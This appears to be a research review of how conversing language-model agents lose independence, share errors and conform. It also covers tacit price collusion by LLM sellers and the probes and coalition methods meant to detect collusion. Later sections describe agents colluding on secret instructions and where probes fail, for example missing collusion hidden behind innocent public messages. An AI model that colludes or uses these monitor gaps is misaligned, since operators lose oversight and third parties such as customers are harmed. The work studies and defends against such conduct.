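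This also explains why accuracy hardly changed. When the third agent joins the other two, the majority's answer stays the same, but the operator loses the dissenting vote, a warning that the answer might be wrong. An agent that gives in may still represent the premise of its original answer, as in the silent dissent experiments, but the operator can't see that from a count of votes.

### Effective independent voters

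The number of effective independent voters expresses this loss in a single figure. Suppose n agents answer a question, the error of each has variance s², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

[n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = (s² / n) × [1 + (n − 1) r]

The average of m independent agents would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1) r]

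which for three agents is

m = 3 / (1 + 2r)

Three agents count as three voters when r = 0 and as one when r = 1. When r = 0.3, they count as 3 / 1.6, or about 1.9 voters. When r = 0.95, they count as 3 / 2.9, or about 1.03, so the second and third agents add almost nothing. The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for majority votes.

Batra and colleagues scored each agent as right or wrong on every question and estimated the correlation r from the scores. After twelve rounds, on questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, while three reflecting agents were worth 1.70 to 2.10. These figures imply correlations of about 0.90 to 0.97 in debate and 0.21 to 0.38 in reflection.

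A low figure means that the agents' agreement is no extra evidence, but doesn't by itself mean that the group has got worse. Agents that give the same answer are all right or all wrong together, so a unanimous group counts as one voter by definition, even if its members pooled their knowledge and all reached the right answer. By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting ones. The direct evidence of harm is again the rate of unanimous mistakes, which was 40% to 57% on these questions after twelve rounds of debate and 9% to 21% after reflection. This evidence comes from only about 45 groups, so the uncertainty is large.

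The choice of questions also makes the reflecting agents look more independent than they are, because it excludes every question on which all three made the same mistake from the start. Across all the questions with a reference answer, three rounds of reflection left 1.27 to 1.62 effective voters, and three rounds of debate left 1.07. Three copies that never communicated were therefore already equivalent to fewer than two independent voters. The larger loss of independence occurred without communication, and communication removed most of what remained.

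### Errors that models share before they talk

Different models also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models separately judged the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective voters. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

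When models are wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this happens well over one time in three, the rate expected if models chose randomly among three wrong options. It happens more with models from the same developer and with more accurate models, so picking better models doesn't make their errors more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), although for 98.4% of them at least one model was right.

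Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and r is 0.3, both will accept 4% + 0.3 × 16% = 8.8% of them, more than twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

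The team tested 15 models, with up to 405 billion parameters, and compared their written verdicts with those of probes trained to read truth from hidden states. The probes agreed on false claims less often (9.1% of cases, compared with 13.3% for the written verdicts) because they were more accurate. But their errors were just as correlated as the written ones (0.28 compared with 0.25), although the models had never exchanged a message. Finding the same probe errors in two agents after a conversation therefore wouldn't be evidence that the conversation had caused them.

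Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly. Each model's own error rate affected false agreement about as much as the correlation did.

Correlations between pairs also don't show how often a whole group is wrong at once, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. If the agents are fully independent, all three will be wrong together on an eighth of the questions. But they could all be wrong on a quarter of the questions, or on none, with the same pairwise correlations. An operator who wants to know how often the whole group fails has to count those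 failures directly.

### What debate adds to a shared misjudgement

The most thorough separation of old and new errors comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The error of an estimate is its distance from the truth in powers of ten, so an estimate that is a hundred times too high has an error of 2. They split each error into parts:

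error = μ + c_j + u

μ is the model's overall tendency to estimate too high or too low. c_j is its additional average error on question j, which every copy of the model shares, and u is what varies from one attempt to the next. Averaging many attempts reduces only u.

Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models before any communication. The shared part, c_j, accounted for 90.6% of the variance in the typical model. Thirty copies were therefore equivalent to only 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent agents under the formula for effective voters. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%.

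This doesn't mean that the copies influenced each other. On any one question, the copies' errors were essentially uncorrelated after the average error was subtracted. The high correlation appears only across questions, because all the copies misjudge the same ones. So agents that have copied one another and agents that have never communicated can have the same number of effective voters.

The agents then saw their teammates' answers and revised their own over two more rounds. In teams of five, the typical spread between their estimates fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 powers of ten. With most models, at least three of the five agents gave exactly the same final number on half the questions or more. But the error they shared at the start barely changed.

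In a second set of runs, some agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Their accuracy improved by about the same small amount, but the spread between their answers grew from 0.221 to 0.427. Seeing peers' answers therefore produced the agreement but not the small gain in accuracy, which came from revising. Because of a software fault, some agents in 22.5% of the teams saw a number that their peer hadn't written, but excluding those teams didn't change the main result. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the result may not hold for more capable models.

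*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) adds a condition in which agents receive noise instead of their peers' messages, to separate the effect of the messages' content from the effect of having more text. It also concludes that agents correcting themselves alone do better than copies of one model debating without guidance.

### Rethinking or following

A group-level comparison can't show which agents changed their answers because of their peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues tried to separate those changes from others. Five copies of GPT-4o answered an exam question. If they disagreed, each copy reconsidered its original answer in three separate runs, once alone, once after seeing its peers' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning.

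Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. Of the agents that kept their answer when alone, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when they saw it, which meets Hao and colleagues' strict definition of conformity.

That figure may still be too high. In 1,094 cases, an agent kept its answer when alone but changed it after seeing its peers' answers, and in 581 cases the reverse happened. Some of those 581 agents may have kept their answer because a peer agreed with them. Others reflect only random variation between runs, which must also account for some of the apparent conformity. Running each condition several times per agent would give a better estimate.

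Even a small change in the wording of the instruction can affect how often a model changes its answer. On another set of questions, the model changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A control without peers must therefore use the same instruction as the debate. The baseline also varies between models, from 12% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% in Qwen3-Plus.

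Strict conformity corrected 349 wrong answers, made 295 correct ones wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316 cases. Of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, about half had no peer with the right answer. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents reconsidered alone or saw their peers' reasoning, though seeing the reasoning used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong.

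### Removing the peers' text

In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu switched communication on and off during a single run. Ten times, five GPT-4o agents with different personas, such as an activist and a traditionalist, distributed probability over five categories describing gender stereotypes at work. When communication was on, each agent's prompt included its own earlier distribution, the average of the others' distributions, and an instruction on how much weight to give each.

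Liu's coupling factor compares how far agents move with and without communication:

coupling factor = average shift with communication / average shift of isolated agents

The shift is how much an agent's new answer differs from its anchor, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. The anchor is the agent's previous distribution after the software has blended in those of its peers. A factor below 1 means that agents moved less from their anchors than isolated agents did.

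The factor was 0.803 with communication (95% interval 0.740 to 0.873). When Liu switched the messages off, it was 0.978, statistically indistinguishable from 1. When the messages contained irrelevant text from Wikipedia, it was 1.082, so the effect depended on the content of the messages, not just on the added text.

In a smaller set of runs with ten categories, some rounds included the peers' average and others did not. The average shift was 0.046 with the peers' average and 0.116 without it, which is close to the level without any communication, and there was no build-up over the rounds. When the peers' average was refreshed in every round, the shift fell steadily from 0.438 to 0.001. Liu concludes that coupling depends on the current prompt and disappears when the peers' text is removed.

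One would expect this of models with fixed weights. In an ordinary conversation, though, old messages stay in the transcript, so their influence would persist until someone deleted them.

The coupling factor has several limits as evidence of convergence:

- It measures the agents' outputs. Liu calls the coupling "representational" but did not record hidden states.
- It compares each agent with its own anchor, not with the other agents, so a low factor doesn't by itself show that the agents' answers moved closer together. Liu did compare the agents' outputs directly in a smaller set of runs, and their cosine similarity was above 0.97 with communication and between 0.55 and 0.81 without it. This is better evidence that the outputs converged.
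- The isolated baseline had three agents and the main condition had five. Using the five-agent runs without messages as the baseline gives a similar factor of 0.82, so the mismatch doesn't explain the main result. But when only three agents communicated, the factor was 1.14, in the opposite direction. Liu gives no uncertainty range for that figure.
- No condition showed agents only their own earlier distribution. That distribution and the instruction to give it weight could make an agent steadier even without peers, so Liu treats the reduction as an upper limit on the peers' effect.

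### Dialogue between robots in a house

Talking can also make agents' information less alike. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) started two agents, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, in different rooms of a simulated house. The agents had to complete household tasks together, but each could see only part of the house. In some conditions they could exchange messages.

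For each agent, the researchers listed what it had seen, then added everything its partner had told it to get a list of its beliefs. The overlap between the two agents' belief lists is the number of items on both divided by the number on either. The table gives the overlap at the end of the task for agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column is derived from the researchers' figures and leaves out hallucinated items, which are items that one agent mentioned when neither had seen them.

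| Condition | Things seen | Beliefs | Beliefs without hallucinated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Messages take up a turn | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The same, with messages encouraged | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Messages are free | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| The same, with messages encouraged | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Dialogue lowered the overlap in the agents' beliefs from 0.92 to between 0.51 and 0.63. In every dialogue condition, their beliefs overlapped even less than their observations. About two thirds of all mentions in the two main dialogue conditions referred to things neither agent had seen. When the researchers excluded hallucinated items, beliefs overlapped more than observations. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that grounded dialogue aligns the agents, but that invented content cancels the benefit.

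Even without hallucinated items, the overlap in beliefs stayed below that of the silent agents, who had explored more of the same rooms. The scoring largely determines the direction of both effects. When an agent mentions something it has invented, the item goes on its partner's list but not on its own, so the overlap must fall. The overlap must rise when an agent mentions something real that only it has seen, because the item ends up on both lists. The sizes of the effects are informative, but the study doesn't show that the models themselves held different beliefs. Showing that would have required asking the agents what was in the house or examining their hidden states.

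Dialogue nearly eliminated duplicated effort. The agents chose the same action at the same time in 94% of joint decisions when silent, and in 1.5% when they could talk but each message used a turn. Yet their success rate fell from 71% to 53%. So two agents can coordinate their actions better while their information becomes less alike and their results get worse.

### Collective bias in populations

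In larger populations, communication can turn a slight tendency into a uniform choice. Much of the evidence comes from the naming game. As *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes it, two randomly chosen agents meet, each picks a word from a fixed list, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. The agents remember their recent encounters, and populations settle on one word even though the agents are never told to agree with the whole population.

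Some words win more often than others, even when individual agents show no preference at the start. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the researchers who found this collective bias, defends the result against critics who think the models may just reproduce what they learned about such games in training. The bias could arise even if an agent chooses evenly between two words when its memory is empty, because it might be a little quicker to abandon one of them after a failed match. Repeated encounters would then favour the other word, so the bias could come from the model's fixed weights and become visible only through interaction.

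The outcome is more predictable in larger populations. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) summarises experiments with large populations of simulated agents, which chose words using probabilities taken from real models. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words.

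De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separated the agents' own bias from their influence on each other. Identical agents on a grid each answered yes or no after seeing their four neighbours' answers. De Nobili then fitted a model from physics with one term for the agents' bias and another for the pull of their neighbours. The bias was much stronger, so most of the agreement came from the agents sharing the same bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) added an adjustable push towards one option. When the push was strong enough and the agents' answers had little randomness, the whole group chose that option.

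A population can also agree by chance. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports naming games among 24 GPT-4o agents, with no reward and no right answer, in which early random choices spread through the group. When agents adapt more strongly to each other, a weak bias has less effect on the outcome and chance has more. An operator could distinguish chance from a shared bias by running the same population several times, because a shared bias would tend to produce the same winning name each time, while chance would produce different ones.

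A group's total bias therefore isn't always the sum of the bias its agents start with and the bias the conversation adds. The two were nearly separate in the Fermi problems, where debate removed disagreement without changing the shared error, but they depend on each other in the naming game, where interaction amplifies a tendency the agents already had.

### Is the shared text enough?

All of these results can be explained by the text the agents exchanged. Reading a message changed an agent's hidden states, but that change was how the text had its effect, not a separate cause.

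Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, tested whether an agent's hidden states carry a message's effect on its answer. They recorded the states just after the agent read a message, removed or scrambled the message, and put the recorded states back. This reproduced more than 96% of the changes of answer that the message had caused. States recorded after a different message reproduced 41% in Gemma-3-4B and 55% in Qwen3-4B. The states therefore carry the effect of a particular message, although a model always has to compute its answer from its hidden states.

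In another test, Meng and colleagues had the two agents swap roles, so that the original sender received a message. They then applied the resulting change in its states to the original receiver, which pushed the receiver's answer in the opposite direction from the original message. If conversation brought both agents into a common state, one might expect the two changes to push the same way, but the agents had read different messages, which may be enough to explain the reversal.

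Batra and colleagues tested whether a peer's hidden state could replace its words. They took the state from which the peer would give its answer, translated it into the receiving model's format, and inserted it in place of the message. The inserted state had at most about 11% of the effect of the written response between Qwen and Llama, and 4% or less in the two other pairs of models. It moved the receiver towards the peer's answer whether or not that answer was right. A single state therefore carries some persuasive information, but far less than the full message.

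Internal states could matter more if agents exchanged them directly. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) tested systems in which one agent passes on its cache, the stored results of its computations on the text so far. The content of the cache made a large difference when the sender had private information that the receiver needed, and little or none otherwise. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adds that a better task score doesn't by itself show that the receiver used the message. Experiments also need a control in which the sender passes on the wrong content, such as the cache from a different question.

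When agents communicate in ordinary text, similarity between their hidden states might still help predict which agents will adopt each other's mistakes. To show this, a study would have to measure this similarity before and during a debate, then test whether it predicts the rise in shared errors among agents that read the same messages and were equally accurate at the start. None of the experiments here recorded both hidden-state similarity and shared errors.

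## Whether internal coupling bears on collusion

Collusion means that agents coordinate towards an outcome that their operator or third parties have not sanctioned. The worry that conversing models might drift into it through their internal states rests on four premises:

1. Interaction couples the agents' internal states.
2. Coupling makes coordination easier.
3. Some of that coordination will be unwanted.
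4. The coordination may show in hidden states before it shows in text.

The evidence for premise 1 is good if coupling only means that one agent's states depend on the other's messages. The claim that the agents grow more similar is stronger, and nobody has tested it with adequate controls.

Premise 2 has only correlational support. Models with more similar representations cooperated more in games, and pairs with higher synchrony did better in role-play, but neither study varied the coupling. Debate does make agents less independent, though they can share a mistake without carrying out a joint plan.

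Premise 3 is about people's interests as much as about models. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion as agents communicating and then taking actions that an outside party considers harmful. The definition leaves out intentions and benefits to the agents because it isn't clear that language models have consistent preferences. Under this definition, two agents that settle on a common price may be colluding if they work for rival shops but doing their job if they work for two branches of one shop, even though the coupling could be the same in both cases.

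Researchers have tested premise 4 with probes, mostly on agents instructed to collude. But even if all four premises hold in some cases, agents can collude with very little coupling or be strongly coupled without colluding.

### Sellers that communicate only through prices

Firms can keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models do it too. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It had no other contact with its competitor and was not told that the competitor was a machine. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention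 collusion.

Each unit cost 1 to make. If the market lasted a single period, competing firms would charge 1.47, the Nash equilibrium, at which neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Agents told that a lower price usually sells more charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods. Agents given instructions that stressed profit instead charged more, and their profits came close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 the team repeated the second version with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79.

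*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports similar behaviour when agents choose how much of several goods to produce, rather than what to charge. The agents divided the market among themselves.

Fish and colleagues also examined whether plans to avoid price wars led the agents to set higher prices. Of 88,419 sentences from the plans that the agents wrote for themselves, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The team then went back to early periods, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. The team erased the agent's other notes in both tests, so the erasure alone can't explain the opposite effects.

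The agents responded to each other's prices, though weakly. Fish and colleagues fitted

price now = constant + a × own last price + b × competitor's last price

and found a = 0.484 and b = 0.103 under the profit-stressing instructions. If the competitor cut its price by 0.10 and kept it there, the agent would eventually cut its own by 0.10 × b / (1 − a), or about 0.02. Under the other instructions the cut would be about 0.003. These are averages over the price changes that happened to occur, so a deep cut might provoke a stronger response. But the visible dependence between the sellers was slight, even though their prices were well above the competitive level.

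### What makes the high prices last

In the standard theory, tacit collusion depends on incentives and information. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a model in which both sellers charge a high price until one undercuts, after which both charge the competitive price for good. Let π_c be a seller's profit per period while prices are high, π_d its profit in the period when it undercuts, and π_n its profit per period at competitive prices. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period's profit relative to this one's. Keeping the price high pays if

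π_c / (1 − δ) ≥ π_d + δπ_n / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (π_d − π_c) / (π_d − π_n)

If the three profits are 10, 14 and 8, δ must be at least 4/6, or 0.67. A seller that can't reliably detect price cuts can't credibly threaten to punish them, so collusion then requires more patience. The condition doesn't include any measure of how similar the sellers are internally.

Keppo and colleagues tested the theory's predictions with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. They set an agent's patience by giving it a time horizon in its instructions. The table shows how far prices ended above the competitive level.

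| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| A 32-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
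| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data more than halved the price increase, while a difference in model size hardly affected it. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one. In Q-learning, an older method, a program learns an estimated value for each action by trial and error. A Q-learning agent's failure to collude with a language model could mean that colluding agents need to be alike, but the two kinds of agent also explore and learn in very different ways.

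Similar agents don't always collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Two agents that chose one price every period, after seeing the full recent history of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high. Two agents that saw only summaries, and assigned new probabilities to possible prices every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive level. The agents within each pair were perfectly matched, so the difference in prices came from how the operator had set them up. The set-ups differed in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

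Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. The word can also mislead, as one of their comparisons with simpler software shows. The UCB algorithm tracks the average profit from each price and favours prices that have done well or that it has rarely tried. It doesn't use language or model its competitor. When two copies competed, each learning only from its own profits, their prices ended up 93% of the way from cost to the maximum allowed. This may be because identical copies tend to try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns how profitable undercutting is.

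Tacit collusion therefore doesn't require conversation, so it doesn't require models to converge during one. It usually involves coupling in the broadest sense, because each seller's profit and later prices depend on what the other charges. But even this coupling isn't necessary under the definition used by Fish and colleagues, which counts any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. Under that definition, two copies of a model that preferred high prices would be colluding even if they ignored each other completely.

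### Teams that are coupled and honest

Agents that work together as intended are also coupled. For example, if a programming agent fixes the bugs that a testing agent reports, its states and outputs depend on the tester's.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) developed tests for this kind of group structure that use only the agents' outputs. In the experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't exchange messages or see each other's guesses. After each round, they all received the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". If every agent corrects its guess the same way, the total overshoots, so the group does better when its members adjust differently.

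The tests look for synergy, which is information that several agents' outputs provide together but not separately. Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the group's next error depends only on whether their guesses matched. Either guess alone provides no information about the error, but the two together determine it, so the synergy is one bit.

Riedl measures this in three ways:

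- For each pair of agents, the first test estimates how much synergy their current guesses contain about the pair's next guesses.
- For the whole group, the second calculates I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ I(X_k,t; V_t+1), where V is the group's total error and X_k is agent k's guess. A positive value means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate guesses do in total.
- For each set of three agents, the third measures how well their guesses jointly predict the group's next error, and how much the third agent adds to the best pair.

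Riedl compared the results with shuffled data to rule out chance. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. The other shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which preserved each agent's own pattern but broke any alignment between them.

Each of three conditions had 200 groups. Agents received only the rules in the first, the rules and a persona in the second, and the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do in the last. All three conditions showed evidence of synergy, but sets of three agents predicted the group's next error better than chance only with the instruction to think about others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Adding a third agent to the best pair improved the prediction very little, so the structure was mainly alignment between pairs.

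The evidence is clearer for all the groups together than for any one of them. On the whole-group test, only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance should produce if the test is well calibrated. The overall result comes from combining all the groups and from corrected estimates that were typically above zero, so someone monitoring a single group would learn little from this test.

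Coordination also didn't guarantee success, as the three conditions had similar success rates. More importantly for collusion, these agents were following their instructions, but a price-fixing ring could produce the same statistics. The tests work on models whose hidden states are inaccessible, but they can't show whether anyone has approved the coordination.

### Splitting agents into coalitions

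Berg and colleagues look for group structure in hidden states instead. They define a coalition as a set of agents whose hidden states depend more on one another than on those of the other agents, and look for it in four steps:

1. Record every agent's hidden state on many occasions.
2. Estimate the mutual information between each pair of agents.
3. Treat the results as a network in which each link's strength is the mutual information between two agents.
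4. Split the network where the links are weakest.

Simply minimising the total strength of the cut links would often isolate one weakly connected agent. The method therefore looks for a low value of the normalised cut,

Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(A, B) / vol(B)

where cut(A, B) is the total strength of the links between groups A and B, and vol(A) adds up the strengths of all the links of each agent in A. Checking every possible split is impractical for large groups. Berg and colleagues use a standard approximation called spectral partitioning, which calculates one number for each agent from the network and separates the agents with positive numbers from those with negative ones.

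Suppose four agents form two pairs, with mutual information of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between agents in different pairs. Splitting the network into the two pairs cuts four weak links, with a total strength of 0.4. Each agent's links add up to 1.1, so each group has a volume of 2.2, and the normalised cut is 0.4/2.2 + 0.4/2.2 = 0.36. Splitting it into two groups that each contain one agent from each pair would give 1.82.

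The method returns a split even when there are no coalitions. Berg and colleagues test whether the split is meaningful by dividing the average mutual information within groups by the average between them. The ratio is 9 in this example, and a ratio near 1 means there is no real boundary.

The first test of the method used twelve small neural networks that learned to choose among four actions. The networks formed three groups of four, each containing two pairs. Each network earned rewards for choosing the same action as the rest of its group, with a bonus for matching its partner. After training, the method's first split kept all three groups intact in four of five runs, and further splits recovered all six pairs in every run. When two networks swapped groups partway through training, the recovered groups changed to match, although average rewards soon returned to their earlier level.

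### The control with 98.4% agreement

As a control, Berg and colleagues divided twelve networks into three groups of four and trained each network separately to imitate its group's fixed rule. The networks never communicated, and no network's reward depended on another's actions. Given the same inputs, networks in the same group chose the same action 98.4% of the time. A program that grouped the networks by their actions found three perfect "coalitions".

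The team then gave every network its own random inputs and measured the hidden states. Mutual information within groups was 1.01 times that between groups, so the method found no coalitions. When all the networks received the same inputs, the three groups reappeared in the hidden states. Networks that had never interacted looked like coalitions only because they were processing the same data, which demonstrates the shared-input confound.

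Berg and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that their method detects genuine coupling and not just similar behaviour. The control doesn't establish this, because it could hardly have come out differently. Each network's hidden state depends only on its weights and its current input. If two networks receive independent inputs, their hidden states must be independent too, however the networks were trained. Networks that had learned to cooperate would also have a ratio near 1 in this test.

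In the successful experiments, each network's input included one target that it shared with its group and another that it shared with its partner. These shared targets alone would make a network's hidden states depend most on its partner's, less on those of other group members, and least on those of other groups, which is the pattern the method found. Untrained networks with the same inputs would probably show much of this pattern. The experiments lack a comparison between cooperating networks and separately trained ones that receive identical inputs.

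### Four names inside one small model

In the language-model part of the study, one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, processed short descriptions of four people called Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. The "agents" were the hidden states at the four names, halfway through the model's layers. The same model computed all four states in a single pass through the text, and no agent sent a message, so this part of the study didn't involve conversing agents.

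The method recovered the teams in all five repeats when 200 descriptions placed the people in two teams, but its split was inconsistent when everyone belonged to one team. The difference in mutual information was small, with a ratio of 1.086 for two teams and 1.004 for one. The method also recovered teams that the text only implied, for example when Alice gave Bob a report and Carol separately shared data with Dave.

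Berg and colleagues randomised the names and the order in which the teams appeared. But in their examples, teammates' names are usually close together, so distance in the text may explain part of the result.

When the team labels conflicted with the described behaviour, the method grouped agents by label. If the text put Alice on a team with Bob but described her working closely with Carol, the method grouped Alice with Bob. It grouped her with Carol only when the labels were absent. If this also happens with real agents, a monitor might recover the teams that an operator named in the prompt and miss a different alliance that formed during the conversation. Berg and colleagues recommend their method for flagging groups that deserve a closer look, not for detecting collusion or intent.

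### Probes for collusion

Other researchers have trained probes to recognise colluding agents. Rose and colleagues created NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks for testing such detectors. In its main part, committees of agents discuss 50 scenarios, and in some runs a few members have secret instructions to steer the decision. A probe scores each agent's hidden state, and a formula combines these scores into a group score.

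Researchers usually report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two colluders score 3 and 5, and two honest agents score 1 and 4. The colluder has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

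For each of four models, the best detector trained on committee discussions reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game in which some players colluded through hidden signals. The best way to combine the agents' scores varied between tasks, so an operator who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the probe had detected coupling, because a probe of this kind reads one agent at a time and could succeed by detecting something each colluder has separately, such as a secret instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) investigated this possibility in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*

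### The instruction or the decision

In earlier tests, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added decliners, agents that received the same instruction and a note that they had decided not to follow it. They also added honest coordinators, which had a private channel and an innocent reason to use it.

Most of the experiments used committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B. One committee had to decide whether to fix security holes in voting software before an election or trust the vendor's assurances. Two of its members had secret instructions to favour the vendor. Each committee held four rounds of discussion and then voted.

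After the vote, a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option detected collusion with an AUROC of 0.990, without using hidden states. The rule could not work before the vote because there were no votes to check. Mohsin and Rahman therefore based their main results on the discussion alone and included failed attempts to collude.

A probe trained by NARCBench's method did not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that were told to collude but declined (AUROC 0.46). A re-implementation of AcMAS, a published detector that looks for hidden states unlike those of normal agents, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of decliners. Both detectors responded to agents that had received the instruction to collude, whether or not they followed it.

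Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe, with decliners among its honest examples. It separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and private messages from the agents' contexts and recomputed the hidden states for the same public messages. The probe had mainly been detecting the instruction, or the note about declining it.

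To look for the decision itself, the team gave agents the collusion instruction but told them they could choose whether to join. By the broadest count, 1,802 joined the scheme and 560 refused. Both groups received the instruction, so a probe trained to separate joiners from refusers can't rely on it.

| Comparison (AUROC) | Stronger probe | Free-choice probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and decliners, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
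| Colluders and decliners, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Colluders and honest coordinators, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Joiners and refusers with the same instruction | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The score of 0.73 suggests that hidden states contain some information about the decision, not only about the instruction. Removing text gives a probe inputs unlike its training data, which may explain part of the stronger probe's drop in accuracy. But the free-choice probe was tested with the same change and kept more of its accuracy. In repeats on a code-review task and with two other models, the stronger probe scored 0.75 to 0.80 without the instruction, so its predictions didn't depend on the instruction alone.

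Much of what the free-choice probe detects seems to be private agreement. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, which also agree with their partners in private. A monitor therefore faces the difficulty with premise 3 again, because innocent and harmful cooperation can look alike in the models' internal activity.

A probe with a respectable AUROC can also be a poor alarm when collusion is rare. With additional honest examples in its training data, the free-choice probe caught 45% of attempts at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of non-colluding committees. If one committee in a thousand colluded, then among 100,000 committees the probe would catch 45 of the 100 that colluded and wrongly flag 999 others, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

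The models seem to use the information that the stronger probe detects. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from colluders' hidden states, the share of collusion attempts that succeeded fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction made no such difference. But adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of agents that had declined to collude didn't make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman think the direction represents an active goal that the agent hasn't refused. An agent acting alone could also have such a goal, so detecting one isn't evidence that two agents' states have become linked.

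### Inside before text

Hidden states can reveal a collusive goal that public messages don't. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. The stronger probe detected 77% of these attempts, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe mostly detects the instruction in the agents' prompts, so it is useful to a monitor that can't see those prompts. For the same reason, its success is weak evidence that coordination between agents appears in their hidden states before it appears in their messages.

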